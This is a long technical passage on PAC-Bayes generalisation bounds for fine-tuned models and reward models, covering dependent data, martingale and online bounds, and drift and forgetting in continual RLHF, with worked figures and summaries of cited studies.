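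The researchers take this to mean that training on mathematics produces skills that transfer widely. Format may partly explain the result, since the mathematics and general-knowledge tasks both require the final answer in the same kind of box, while Text-to-SQL has its own format.

These results are more informative about behaviour under changed conditions than the PAC-Bayes certificates, which cover only prompts from the training source. They require prompts from the new domain and a program that can check the answers. Each of the 12 bounds holds with 95% probability on its own. For all of them to hold together with that probability, the penalty would have to rise from 2.4 to 3.1 points.

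### What PAC-Bayes adds

PAC-Bayes lets a developer choose among any number of policies using the same data. A held-out test can also allow for such a choice, with a penalty that grows slowly with the number of candidates. To choose the best of M finished policies with m₀ test prompts, the developer replaces ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality with ln(M/δ). With 4,096 prompts, the penalty rises from 1.9 points for one policy to 3.0 for a hundred and 4.5 for a million. It would reach the 10.9 points of the mathematics certificate at about 10⁴⁰ candidates. PAC-Bayes is needed when training itself searches a much larger space on the same data, as it does when choosing among 2⁷⁷²⁶ possible files.

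The bound can also guide training, as it did for Dziugaite and Roy. It determines how much an extra bit of description must improve accuracy to be worthwhile, whereas a held-out test gives no reason to prefer a shorter description. The researchers used the bound this way to choose the number of quantisation levels.

A short description also helps explain the result. The mathematics student's file has 0.017 bits per prompt in the dataset, far too few to store the answers. If the base model hadn't seen the problems, the student can't have improved by memorising them one by one. A held-out test would show that the student generalises, but not how little it had to learn.

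PAC-Bayes should help most when data are so scarce that holding some out for testing harms the model. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, using synthetic classification problems of 30 and 60 data points. To give PAC-Bayes its best chance, they used 80,000 practice problems of the same kind to train two sets of learning algorithms, one to produce the tightest possible PAC-Bayes bounds and the other to do as well as possible on held-out data.

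The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bounds, which use the binary KL divergence. But the tightest bounds came from a held-out test with the exact binomial formula. This formula finds the highest error rate at which the observed number of mistakes, or fewer, would have a probability of at least δ. For example, with one mistake on 18 test points and δ = 0.1, the Chernoff bound on the error rate is 24.4% and the binomial bound is 20.0%. Foong and colleagues proved that when the posterior equals the prior, no bound from the standard PAC-Bayes proof can be tighter than the Chernoff bound, which is itself looser than the binomial bound.

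However, the models with the tightest guarantees were not the most accurate. When the held-out method used 40% of the data to train its model and the PAC-Bayes method used 40% to build its prior, the held-out method's true error rate was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes method, which could also learn from the remaining 60%. With so little data, a developer may have to choose between a more accurate model and a tighter guarantee.

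Fine-tuning datasets are usually much larger than this, and the advantage of PAC-Bayes shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. A 26-byte adapter trained on all 7,500 GSM8K training problems would have a penalty of about 10 points, even if the developer measured its accuracy on every problem without sampling error. Reserving 1,500 problems for a test would reduce the penalty to 3.2 points and leave 6,000 for training.

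## What remains of the bound when data points depend on each other

The fourth inference, that the guarantee still holds under continual fine-tuning, can fail because new data depend on old data. Each round adds comparisons of responses from a policy that earlier comparisons helped to train. The source of the data may also change over time, but dependence alone can invalidate a bound.

### Where the proof fails

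For a fixed model with true error rate R and k mistakes on n comparisons, the PAC-Bayes proof bounds the average of exp(n·kl(k/n‖R)) by at most 2√n. With 50,000 independent comparisons, this bound is about 447.

Suppose the dataset consists of 500 distinct comparisons, each repeated 100 times. A model that gets one copy wrong gets all 100 wrong, so its observed error rate fluctuates as much as it would on 500 comparisons. But the exponent still uses a sample size of 50,000. A model with a true error rate of 50% gets all 500 distinct comparisons right with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and the exponential is then 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. This outcome alone contributes 2⁴⁹⁵⁰⁰ to the average, so the limit of 447 does not hold, and the later steps of the proof, which depend on it, no longer follow.

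The proof is valid again with n = 500. At a parameter KL of 500 nats and 95% confidence, the added term is √(506.8/1,000), or 0.71. A developer who used all 50,000 comparisons as n would get 0.07. With a training error of 25%, that developer would report a bound of 32%, but the valid bound is 96%.

Preference data usually have a weaker form of this dependence, because many comparisons share a prompt, an annotator or a ranking. The effective sample size is the number of independent data points that would give the same bound.

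Weak dependence may do little harm in practice. If the losses on five comparisons with the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the average loss on 50,000 comparisons varies about as much as it would on 35,700 independent ones. But the correlation differs from model to model, and the proof needs a limit on it that holds for every model under the prior. Without more information, the developer has to assume the worst case and use the number of prompts, 10,000, as the sample size.

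### Dependency graphs

Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, give a general method for this kind of counting. Draw a graph with one node per data point and a line between any two that depend on each other. Then colour the nodes so that no line joins two of the same colour. Each colour now marks a set of independent data points, to which the original moment bound applies. Averaging over the colours gives

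kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (χ/n) × [KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + χ)/(δχ))],

where χ is the smallest number of colours that works. (The theorem uses a slightly more flexible version that allows fractions of colours.) The effective sample size is n/χ. In the example with repeats, the 100 copies of a comparison need 100 different colours, so the effective sample size is 500.

The left-hand side of the bound still contains the ordinary risk, but the method requires all the data points to have the same distribution and the developer to know which ones depend on each other.

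The graph can represent several kinds of dependence at once. Suppose 40 annotators label 1,250 comparisons each, on 10,000 prompts with five comparisons per prompt. Two comparisons depend on each other if they share a prompt or an annotator. A set of independent comparisons can include at most one from each annotator, so the graph needs at least 1,250 colours. A theorem by Dénes Kőnig shows that 1,250 are enough. The effective sample size is therefore 40, the same as if the annotators were the only source of dependence.

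Comparing the same responses many times does little to tighten the bound. Ralaivola and colleagues prove that all the possible pairs among ℓ independent items count as only ℓ/2 data points, rounded down, so the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 responses count as 500. If a developer compares each of 50 unsafe responses with each of 1,000 safe ones, the 50,000 pairs count as 50. The extra pairs make the measured error rate less noisy, but the formula doesn't account for this.

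The method can also greatly understate the effective sample size. If only two of 50,000 comparisons depend on each other, the graph needs two colours and the effective sample size drops to 25,000. Discarding one of the dependent comparisons raises it to 49,999. The developer should choose which one before computing the bound, because choosing afterwards adds ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, to the numerator.

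### Dependence that fades with time

In a sequence, every data point may depend slightly on all the earlier ones, so the graph needs a separate colour for each point. Mixing conditions handle this case by assuming that dependence fades with distance along the sequence. The coefficient β(a) measures how much knowing the sequence so far changes the probabilities of events at least a steps later.

Ralaivola and colleagues cut the sequence into 2μ blocks of a data points each. Every second block is at least a steps from the next one in its set, so the proof can replace these blocks with independent ones and pay for the difference through β(a). The result is

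kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (1/μ) × [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2(μ + 1)/(δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a)))].

The effective sample size is μ, the number of blocks in each set. Longer blocks reduce β(a) but also reduce μ.

Dependence loosens the bound considerably even when mixing is fast. Suppose β(a) is 2⁻ᵃ, so dependence halves with every step. Blocks of 20 reduce 50,000 comparisons to an effective sample of 1,250. With a KL divergence of 500 nats, the added term is 0.45, compared with 0.07 for independent data. Much shorter blocks would not work, because 2(μ − 1)β(a) would exceed the 5% failure probability.

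The bound again covers the ordinary risk, but it assumes that the sequence is stationary, meaning that all stretches of the same length have the same distribution. It also requires a value for β(a), which the developer usually has to assume. Some dependence never weakens with distance. For example, if the 500 distinct comparisons repeat in the same order 100 times, the first pass determines all the others.

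### A bound for simulated robots

Mixing suits reinforcement learning because a robot's next position depends on its current one but much less on where it was long ago. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) proves a bound for this setting. It models each run of the robot as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The chain's mixing time is roughly the number of steps before its starting state has little effect on its current state.

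The bound covers the discounted return, the sum of a run's rewards with the reward at each step multiplied by another factor of γ. With T runs of H steps, rewards between 0 and R, and a normalised mixing time τ, the posterior's true average return is at least

measured return − √( R²(1 − γ²ᴴ)/(T(1 − γ²)) × τ × [KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)] ).

According to Zitouni and colleagues, earlier PAC-Bayes bounds required a number of runs that grew as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, a factor of 100 million at γ = 0.99. With the new bound, the number grows as 1/(1 − γ), a factor of 100 at the same γ.

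The paper's algorithm, PB-SAC, adds this bound to soft actor-critic, a standard method that trains a policy and a "critic" network that predicts future rewards. Every 20,000 steps, PB-SAC collects 100 new runs of 500 steps each, estimates the mixing time, and adjusts a Gaussian posterior over the policy's weights to improve the bound. It then freezes the policy while the critic learns from 256 policies sampled from the posterior. Without this pause, performance dropped after every update and then recovered.

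The researchers tested PB-SAC on four simulated walking and running robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) for a million steps each, with γ = 0.99 and 90% confidence. It performed about as well as ordinary soft actor-critic. The certified return rose during training, and on HalfCheetah the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps. The paper shows the certificates only as curves, but the size of the penalty can be calculated from the formula. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is about 99. With 100 runs and a parameter KL of zero, the penalty is 1.2 at τ = 1 and 36 at τ = 1,000, the ends of the range tested. At τ = 1,000, a parameter KL of 17 nats is enough to make the bound vacuous.

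A simpler bound would be tighter there. Separate runs of a fixed policy are independent, so a developer can treat each run as one data point and use the ordinary theorem. At 17 nats, the ordinary theorem subtracts about 33, while the Markov bound subtracts 99. The Markov bound is better only when τ is below about 100.

The certificates also depend on assumptions that the experiments don't verify. Nobody knows the true mixing time, so PB-SAC estimates it from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades. Too low an estimate makes the certificate overconfident, so Zitouni and colleagues take the highest of several estimates to reduce this risk. The method also uses importance weights to evaluate one policy on runs from another. The proof assumes that changing one step of a run changes the weighted return by at most that step's largest possible discounted reward. But the weight depends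 on every action in the run, so changing one action can rescale the whole return.

Mixing is even less suitable for language models. The state of a language model includes all the text so far, so responses to different prompts never reach the same state. Whole prompts are the natural independent data points.

### Martingales

A different approach drops the assumption that dependence fades and changes the quantity on the left-hand side of the bound. For a fixed model, ℓᵢ is its loss on comparison i, and Rᵢ is the expected value of that loss given all the earlier comparisons. The difference Rᵢ − ℓᵢ has mean zero given those comparisons, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) extends the PAC-Bayes proof to such totals.

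For independent data, the average of a product equals the product of the averages. The martingale proof instead averages over one comparison at a time, starting with the last and holding the others fixed. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any constant s, the average of exp(s(Rₙ − ℓₙ)) is at most exp(s²/8), regardless of what came before. This bound can be factored out of the product, and the same step repeated for comparison n − 1 and so on back to the first. The average of the whole product is therefore at most exp(ns²/8), the same bound as for independent data.

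The rest of the proof is unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

average of Rᵢ under Q ≤ r(Q) + s/8 + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/(ns).

This is Catoni's bound with λ = ns, so dependence does not increase the right-hand side. For 50,000 comparisons, 500 nats and the best s, the added term is 0.07. Dependence weakens the guarantee by replacing the ordinary risk on the left-hand side with the average conditional risk.

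Suppose a reward model trained on the dataset of 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, has memorised all 500 labels but guesses on any other comparison. Its conditional risk is 50% the first time each comparison appears and zero for the other 99 copies, so it averages 0.5%. Its training error is zero and the martingale bound of about 7% holds, but the model is wrong half the time on new comparisons.

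If the conditional risk Rᵢ is the same for every i, its average is the ordinary risk. Seldin and colleagues prove that the binary-kl bound then also holds, with n + 1 in place of 2√n. Repeated comparisons violate this condition because, once the first copy has appeared, a model's loss on the second is already known.

They also use Bernstein's inequality to prove a version that depends on the variance of the losses given the past. This version helps when errors are rare. For losses of 0 or 1, their formulas give an improvement only if the error rate is below about 22%, so a typical reward model with 25% error would not benefit.

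### Stopping at any time

A developer who collects comparisons in rounds may not know in advance how many there will be. Chugg and colleagues handle this with a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never higher than its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches a given amount. Someone who starts with 1 dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

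In the PAC-Bayes proof, the gambler's money after t comparisons is the average, over models drawn from the prior, of

exp(s × the sum of (Rᵢ − ℓᵢ) − ts²/8).

It starts at 1, and the backward argument above shows that its expected value never rises. We can therefore replace Markov's inequality, which covers only one value of t, with Ville's. The martingale bound then holds for all sample sizes at once, with t in place of n and no other change. The developer can check the bound after every comparison and stop whenever it is low enough.

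The constant s must still be fixed in advance. The table shows the added term, in percentage points, when s is set to its best value for 50,000 comparisons and the parameter KL stays at 500 nats.

| Comparisons so far | Bound valid at all times | Bound designed for this size only |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| 25,000 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| 50,000 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 200,000 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

The loss is small unless the developer stops far from the planned size. Chugg and colleagues need no further assumption about how the data depend on each other, because the left-hand side of the bound is again the average conditional risk.

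### Priors that follow the past

Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, let the prior change as well. Before comparison i arrives, the developer may choose a new prior Pᵢ using all the earlier comparisons. Given the past, this prior is fixed, so the proof can still swap the averages over models and data one step at a time. For losses between 0 and 1 and a constant λ chosen in advance, the average conditional risk of a sequence of posteriors Q₁, Q₂, … is at most

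average of [loss of Qᵢ on comparison i + KL(Qᵢ‖Pᵢ)/λ] + λ/2 + ln(1/δ)/(nλ).

The bound now has one KL term per comparison. Applying an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound to each comparison separately and adding up the results would also let the prior change between comparisons. But for 50,000 comparisons, the best such bound adds 5.3 to the average loss even without any KL terms, which makes it useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

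The most useful case is Qᵢ = Pᵢ, in which the reward model predicts each comparison before training on it. All the KL terms are then zero, and with the best λ the added term is √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), or 1.1 percentage points for 50,000 comparisons. This term doesn't depend on the size of the network, so even the million-weight adapter described earlier, whose standard bound was vacuous, could have a tight bound of this kind.

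Haddouche and Guedj show that updating the posterior one data point at a time, by multiplying it by exp(−λ × loss), gives the same posterior as processing all the data together. With the log loss and λ = 1, each update is Bayes' rule. The developer of a Bayesian reward model can therefore update it as usual, record whether each prediction was right, and compute the bound from the error rate.

The guarantee covers the sequence of models as a whole. If the comparisons are independent, each model's conditional risk is its ordinary risk, so the bound applies to a model picked at random from the sequence. It doesn't apply to the final model alone, even though that model was trained on the most data.

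Unlike the standard theorem, which holds for all posteriors at once, this one holds for a single training procedure. A developer who tries 100 procedures and keeps the best result has to divide δ by 100, which raises the added term to 1.7 points. Each comparison also counts only once, so a second pass through the data adds no evidence.

Haddouche and Guedj tested their algorithms on four small datasets, including breast-cancer diagnoses and house prices. Several of the algorithms did better than online gradient descent, the standard method for such problems. However, the researchers shuffled the data first, which removed any dependence on order, and they reported the losses but not the values of the bounds.

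### An average over the path already travelled

Suppose a developer collects 5,000 comparisons in each of ten rounds. The final reward model has an error rate of 20% on comparisons like those in the first nine rounds and 60% on comparisons like those in the tenth. Its average error rate is (9 × 20 + 60)/10, or 24%. With a KL divergence of 500 nats, the martingale bound would be about 31%. This bound is correct and non-vacuous, but the reward model does worse than chance on the latest policy's responses.

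If the average error rate over ten equal rounds is at most B, the error rate in the last round can still be as high as 10B. To rule out a 50% error rate in that round, the bound on the average would have to be below 5%, but the added term alone is 7 percentage points. The time-uniform and online bounds have the same limitation, as do the token-level bounds for language models, which cover only contexts from the training text.

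The developer can see the 60% error in the tenth round's comparisons and compute a separate bound from those 5,000 comparisons, with an added term of 0.23 at 500 nats. But the next policy will generate responses that nobody has compared. The bound covers conditional risks only up to the last comparison collected, so extending it to the next round requires an assumption about how that round relates to the earlier ones.

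Importance weighting avoids this problem in one case. Flynn and colleagues survey bounds for bandit problems, in which a system takes an action and sees only that action's reward. To evaluate a new policy on data from older ones, they multiply each reward by the action's probability under the new policy and divide by its probability under the policy that chose it. Given the past, the expected value of every weighted reward is then the new policy's true expected reward. The martingale bound therefore applies to the new policy itself, provided the older policies could have taken all of its actions and the source of the prompts and rewards doesn't change.

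In experiments, bounds of this kind gave non-vacuous guarantees for neural-network policies trained on a fixed dataset. The bounds on total lost reward for systems that learn while acting were all loose, because they relied on loose limits on the variance of the weighted rewards.

For a language model, each action is a whole response, and the weights can be very large. If the new policy produces some response 100 times as often as the old one did, the weighted rewards can range from 0 to 100. An added term of 0.07 then becomes 7, even though the unweighted rewards are at most 1. The Bernstein version depends mainly on the average squared weight under the old policy. But when the new policy has a response KL of 10 nats from the old one, that average is at least exp(10), or about 22,000.

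## Continual fine-tuning: changing data, reused priors and forgetting

In continual RLHF, each round of comparisons updates the reward model and then the policy, and the updated policy generates the responses compared in the next round. A certificate computed in one round therefore applies to a data distribution that the round's policy update then changes.

The loop improves the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation shrank from round to round in simulations that used a gold reward model in place of people. The gains began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. The most robust variant started each round's policy from the original base policy, though this left less room for optimisation.

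A guarantee can fail in this loop because the source of the data drifts, the models influence which data people label, or training on new data worsens performance on old tasks.

### Drift

For a loss between 0 and 1, a model's risk on two data sources can differ by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities for any event. If programming prompts grow from 10% to 12% of all prompts and nothing else changes, this distance is 0.02. A reward model that is wrong on every programming comparison and right on all others reaches the limit, because its error rises from 10% to 12%.

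Over several rounds these distances can add up. With a drift of 0.02 per round, the risk can rise by 20 percentage points in ten rounds. The 32.1% bound certified from 50,000 comparisons then becomes 52.1%, which is vacuous. More of the old comparisons would shrink the 7.1-point margin for finite data but not the 20 points for drift. Even with unlimited old data and a 25% training error, the bound would be 45%.

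Old data can therefore hurt as well as help. A developer who wants a guarantee for the next round can apply the martingale bound to the last few rounds and add an allowance for the average drift since then. The table gives the result in percentage points, assuming 5,000 comparisons per round and a parameter KL of 500 nats.

| Rounds used | Margin for finite data | Allowance for drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
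| 1 | 22.4 | 2 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 6 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 11 | 18.1 |

Five rounds give the best result here, and the older half of the data makes the guarantee worse.

These figures assume that the developer knows the drift, which is hard to measure for distributions over text. Response KL gives only a weak bound. By Pinsker's inequality, if the policy moves by D nats, the distribution of pairs of its responses moves by at most √D in total variation. Guaranteeing a drift of at most 0.02 this way would limit the policy to 0.0004 nats per round, and at 1 nat the bound is useless because it equals 1, the largest possible total variation. The coverage coefficient can give a better bound when reward errors are small, but it also has problems when response KL is high.

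Some PAC-Bayes bounds include terms for a change in the data source. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses such a bound as a training objective to recalibrate the Bayesian part of a forecasting system while the system is in use. Computing these terms still requires data or assumptions about the new source.

### Comparisons that the models choose

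The policy generates the responses that people compare, and some developers also select the comparisons where the reward model is least certain. *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) addresses a similar problem, in which the data for each task include actions the learning system selected. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for lifelong learning covered only supervised learning, so the paper proves new ones.

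Selecting which comparisons to label or keep can push the measured error above or below the true rate. Suppose a reward model is uncertain about a fifth of all comparisons, and gets 45% of those and 20% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is 25%. A developer who has people label only the uncertain comparisons will measure 45%. Another developer might discard every label that contradicts a confident prediction, assuming the annotator made a mistake, and would measure about 11%. A bound computed from that 11% would be misleadingly low and could fall below the true error rate.

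Importance weighting can correct for the first kind of selection if the developer knows the selection probabilities. For example, a developer with 50,000 candidate comparisons could label all 10,000 uncertain ones and a random tenth of the others, then count each comparison from that random tenth ten times. The weighted losses would then range from 0 to 10. For a reward model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 5.5 points from these 14,000 labels, and a Bernstein bound would give about 1.4 points if the variance were known. If the 14,000 comparisons were instead chosen at random, Hoeffding's inequality alone would give a margin of 1.0 point. It is simpler to train on the selected comparisons and keep a random sample for the certificate.

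### Yesterday's posterior as today's prior

The previous round's posterior is a valid prior for new comparisons if the developer fixed it before those comparisons arrived. The prior is then fixed given the past, as in Haddouche and Guedj's online bound. The source of the new comparisons is also fixed given the past, even though the policy was trained with the previous reward model. If the comparisons are independent draws from that source, the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem applies to the round.

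This can greatly reduce the parameter KL. If the posterior moves only 50 nats in a round with 5,000 new comparisons, the margin is 7.6 percentage points, compared with 22.5 points for a posterior 500 nats from its prior. That is nearly as small as the 7.1-point margin from using all 50,000 comparisons with the original prior, and it applies to the latest source instead of an average over ten sources.

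A developer who stores the posteriors from earlier rounds can also choose among them after seeing the new data. Choosing among M candidates adds the usual ln M to the bound's complexity term, or 3.0 nats for 20 stored posteriors. *MasFACT* (2026), a method for learning how to connect groups of AI agents, includes this term for its bank of priors from earlier tasks. Its bound also has correction terms because the method compresses the old priors and adapts them to each new task.

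Many developers replay old comparisons during training so that the model doesn't forget them. The bound remains valid if, as with a split dataset, the developer leaves comparisons that shaped the prior out of the empirical risk and the sample size. If the developer counted 45,000 replayed comparisons in a sample of n = 50,000, with a KL divergence of 50 nats, the formula would give a margin of 2.4 points. The valid margin, based on the 5,000 new comparisons, is 7.6 points. To count all the comparisons, the developer would have to return to the original prior, and the KL term would then include everything the model has learned since.

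Reusing the posterior as a prior therefore discards evidence. The sample size in the bound is that of the last batch alone, whether the prior was trained on 45 comparisons or 45,000.

### Recursive PAC-Bayes

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to keep that evidence. If P is the posterior from the previous step, now serving as the prior, the risk of the new posterior Q is

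R(Q) = [R(Q) − γR(P)] + γR(P),

where γ is a constant that the analyst fixes before seeing the new step's data. The part in brackets is called the excess loss. R(P) is the risk of an earlier posterior, so the analyst can bound it in the same way, and so on back to the original prior. If Eₜ is the bound on the excess loss at step t, the bound on the risk is

Bₜ = Eₜ + γBₜ₋₁.

With γ = ½, the excess loss on one data point is 1 if only the new model is wrong, ½ if both models are wrong, 0 if neither is, and −½ if only the old one is. The excess loss varies little when the two models make mostly the same mistakes, which permits a tighter bound. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the ordinary binary-kl bound ignores variance and would lose this advantage. Wu and colleagues instead break the excess loss into three binary variables and bound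 each one separately.

They tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing), which each have 60,000 training images. For the eight-step version, they split each training set into parts of 469 to 30,000 images. Each step trained a posterior on one part and evaluated it on that part and all later ones. On MNIST, the bound fell from 61.2% after the first step to 42.1% after the second and 15.8% after the last. Up to rounding, the final bound is the last excess-loss bound, 7.4%, plus half of the previous step's 16.6% bound. The first bound is halved seven times, so it contributes only about half a percentage point to the final one. The parameter KL fell from about 1,800 nats in the second step to about 18 in the last.

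| Method | MNIST bound | MNIST test error | Fashion bound | Fashion test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prior, all data | 45.7% | 33.5% | 46.4% | 38.4% |
| Prior from half the data | 40.8% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 41.3% |
| Same, with excess loss relative to one fixed model | 19.2% | 15.1% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| Recursive, 2 steps | 32.1% | 13.9% | 40.4% | 26.6% |
| Recursive, 8 steps | 15.8% | 9.7% | 24.2% | 19.2% |

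Two-step recursion gave looser bounds than the best earlier method, so the advantage comes from using more steps. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) restates the result for general losses and applies it to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Dividing the failure probability

A chained bound holds only if every bound in the chain holds, so Wu and colleagues give each of the T steps a failure probability of δ/T. This adds ln T to the numerator, or 2.1 nats for eight steps.

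The same rule applies to a developer who certifies ten rounds separately and wants all ten certificates to hold. At 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 50%. Giving each round a failure probability of 0.5% limits this chance to 5% and adds 2.3 nats to the confidence term in each round's bound.

If the number of rounds is unknown, the developer can give round t a share of δ/(t(t + 1)). The shares (δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on) never add up to more than δ. At round 10, this adds 4.7 nats to the bound's ln(1/δ) term. The developer doesn't need to divide δ if they want only one certificate, for a round chosen in advance, and don't chain it to earlier ones.

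### The chain when the source drifts

The recursive theorem assumes a single i.i.d. sample that the analyst splits up. Wu and colleagues leave data that arrive in externally fixed batches to future work. In continual RLHF, the previous bound covers the previous source, so it needs an allowance for drift, ε, before it can enter the recursion:

Bₜ = Eₜ + γ(Bₜ₋₁ + ε).

With γ = ½, the drift allowances add up to ε/2 + ε/4 + …, which never exceeds ε, so drift doesn't accumulate. But recursion may not be worthwhile. If every round has 5,000 comparisons, a parameter KL of 50 nats and a drift of 0.02, and successive reward models make the same mistakes on 25% of comparisons, the recursive bound settles about 3 points above the bound from the latest round alone, with the previous posterior as the prior. With γ = 1, the old certificate carries over in full, but drift adds 2 points to the bound every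 round. Recursion is more useful when the newest batch is much smaller than the earlier ones and the data source has barely changed.

### Bounds on forgetting

A reward model could satisfy its certificate on the latest comparisons even if it has become worse at judging the kinds of response it learned about earlier. Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, define forgetting as the increase in a model's risk on an old task since it finished learning that task. They use risk on fresh examples, so a model can't avoid forgetting just by memorising its old training data.

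Let P be the posterior after the old task and Q the posterior after the new one. For any positive λ,

old-task risk of Q ≤ new-task training loss of Q + KL(Q‖P)/λ + D,

where D is (1/λ) times the logarithm of the average, over models drawn from P, of exp(λ × [old-task risk − new-task training loss]). The proof is the change-of-measure step from the PAC-Bayes theorem, applied to the difference between the two losses.

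D measures how differently the old posterior's models perform on the two tasks. It doesn't depend on Q, so a developer can train on the other two terms without any old data, but calculating the bound still requires D. A few bad models can dominate D. Suppose one in a thousand of the old posterior's models has an old-task risk 0.5 above its new-task loss, and the rest do equally well on both. With λ = 1,000, D is 0.49. With λ = 10, D is only 0.01, but a parameter KL of 50 nats adds 5 to the bound. The bound has to be large in this example because Q can concentrate entirely on the bad models with a KL of only 6.9 nats.

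The inequality is deterministic. Friedman and Meir also prove a version that replaces the training loss inside D with the true risk on the new task. If the new task's data are i.i.d. and the loss is bounded, this version holds with probability 1 − δ over those data.

Stronger results hold for Gibbs posteriors, which weight each model by exp(−λ × loss), if these weights have non-negative covariance across tasks for models drawn from the original prior. This means that models that do well on one task also tend to do well on the others. The expected risk on each old task is then at most the original prior's risk plus a term that shrinks as that task's dataset grows. This bound doesn't get worse with more tasks or depend on their order, but it is weak for a reward model because an untrained prior is wrong about half the time. A stronger covariance condition makes the bound go to zero, but it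 requires the prior to favour models with almost no loss on either task, which annotator disagreement rules out for preference labels.

The experiments used small networks on sequences of 80 or 100 tasks. In the simplest, each task was to separate points in ten dimensions into two classes. The boundary stayed within 10 degrees of a reference angle, rotated gradually, or turned by 90 degrees halfway through. Two others used handwritten digits: one shuffled the pixels differently for each task, and the other grouped the digits differently. The table gives the average loss on old tasks at the end of training for the algorithm that minimises the first two terms of the bound.

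| Task sequence | Loss on old tasks | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Similar boundaries | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Gradual rotation | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Sudden 90-degree turn | 10.2% | 12.0% |
| Shuffled pixels | 21.2% | 22.8% |
| Regrouped digits | 18.4% | 21.9% |

The bounds are close to the actual losses, but they are not certificates. Friedman and Meir estimated the old-task risk in D from test sets kept for every task, and the bound in the table does not account for sampling error in those estimates. A developer with such test sets could get a valid guarantee more simply by testing the new model on them directly.

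The paper also reports negative forgetting, meaning that performance on old tasks improved, but this doesn't fit its other figures. For similar boundaries, it reports an average loss of 2.0% on each task just after learning it, and a loss of 3.2% on old tasks at the end. By the paper's definition, forgetting should be about +1.2 points, but the paper gives −11.5. The digit experiments have the same discrepancy, so the figures for the loss on old tasks are safer to rely on.

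### Forgetting in fine-tuned language models

More recent work bounds forgetting in language models without PAC-Bayes. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) try to predict before a fine-tuning run how likely the model is to forget a particular fact. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each run, they protected 64 facts and trained the model on new or deliberately false ones.

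For each protected fact, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative. The model has forgotten the fact when the margin falls below zero. A reference run gives the distance a between the margin's lowest point and a boundary just above zero. Small test perturbations show how the margin responds to a change in the weights, and R measures how much that response shifts during the run. If a is greater than R, the probability that the margin crosses the boundary is at most

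exp(−(a − R)² / (2[V + c(a − R)/3])),

where V limits the variance of the accumulated noise and c is the largest effect of a single step. With a = 1, R = 0.4, V = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the probability is at most 0.25%. The randomness here is in the order of the training batches, whereas in a PAC-Bayes bound it is in the draw of the data.

The theorem applies to a linear approximation of the model, so Su and Zhang checked it against actual runs in 112 conditions. A simplified version that ignores R certified 81% of the facts the model hadn't already forgotten in the reference run, but it failed in 14 conditions. Every fact on which it failed had R ≥ a. The complete bound certified only 23.8% of the facts and held in every condition. The model forgot no certified facts across 34,256 fact-run pairs, although the bounds allowed about 131 such cases.

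The approximation's predictions of small changes in the margin correlated at 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual changes, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any the researchers had validated the approximation on. The runs were only 40 or 80 steps long and used plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, a more common training algorithm, the approximation became inaccurate after about ten steps.

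The bound saves little computation compared with direct simulation. If 59 simulated runs all preserve a fact, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of forgetting it is below 5%. The measurements for the bound take as much computation as 38 runs for the shorter length and 68 for the longer one. Both methods cover all the protected facts together.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) bounds the forgetting in a single training step. The main term is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss on the new data. If that loss is four times as high, the developer must halve the learning rate to keep the term the same. The constant of proportionality depends on bounds on the network's derivatives, which developers don't usually know, so the result is more useful for setting the learning rate than for certifying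 a model.

*Global Convergence of Continual Learning on Non-IID Data* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the i.i.d. assumption and proves how fast forgetting shrinks, but only for regression models. The results for nonlinear models require the same weights to be best for every task. For linear models, the best weights may differ between tasks if the differences average out.

### How much a learner must store

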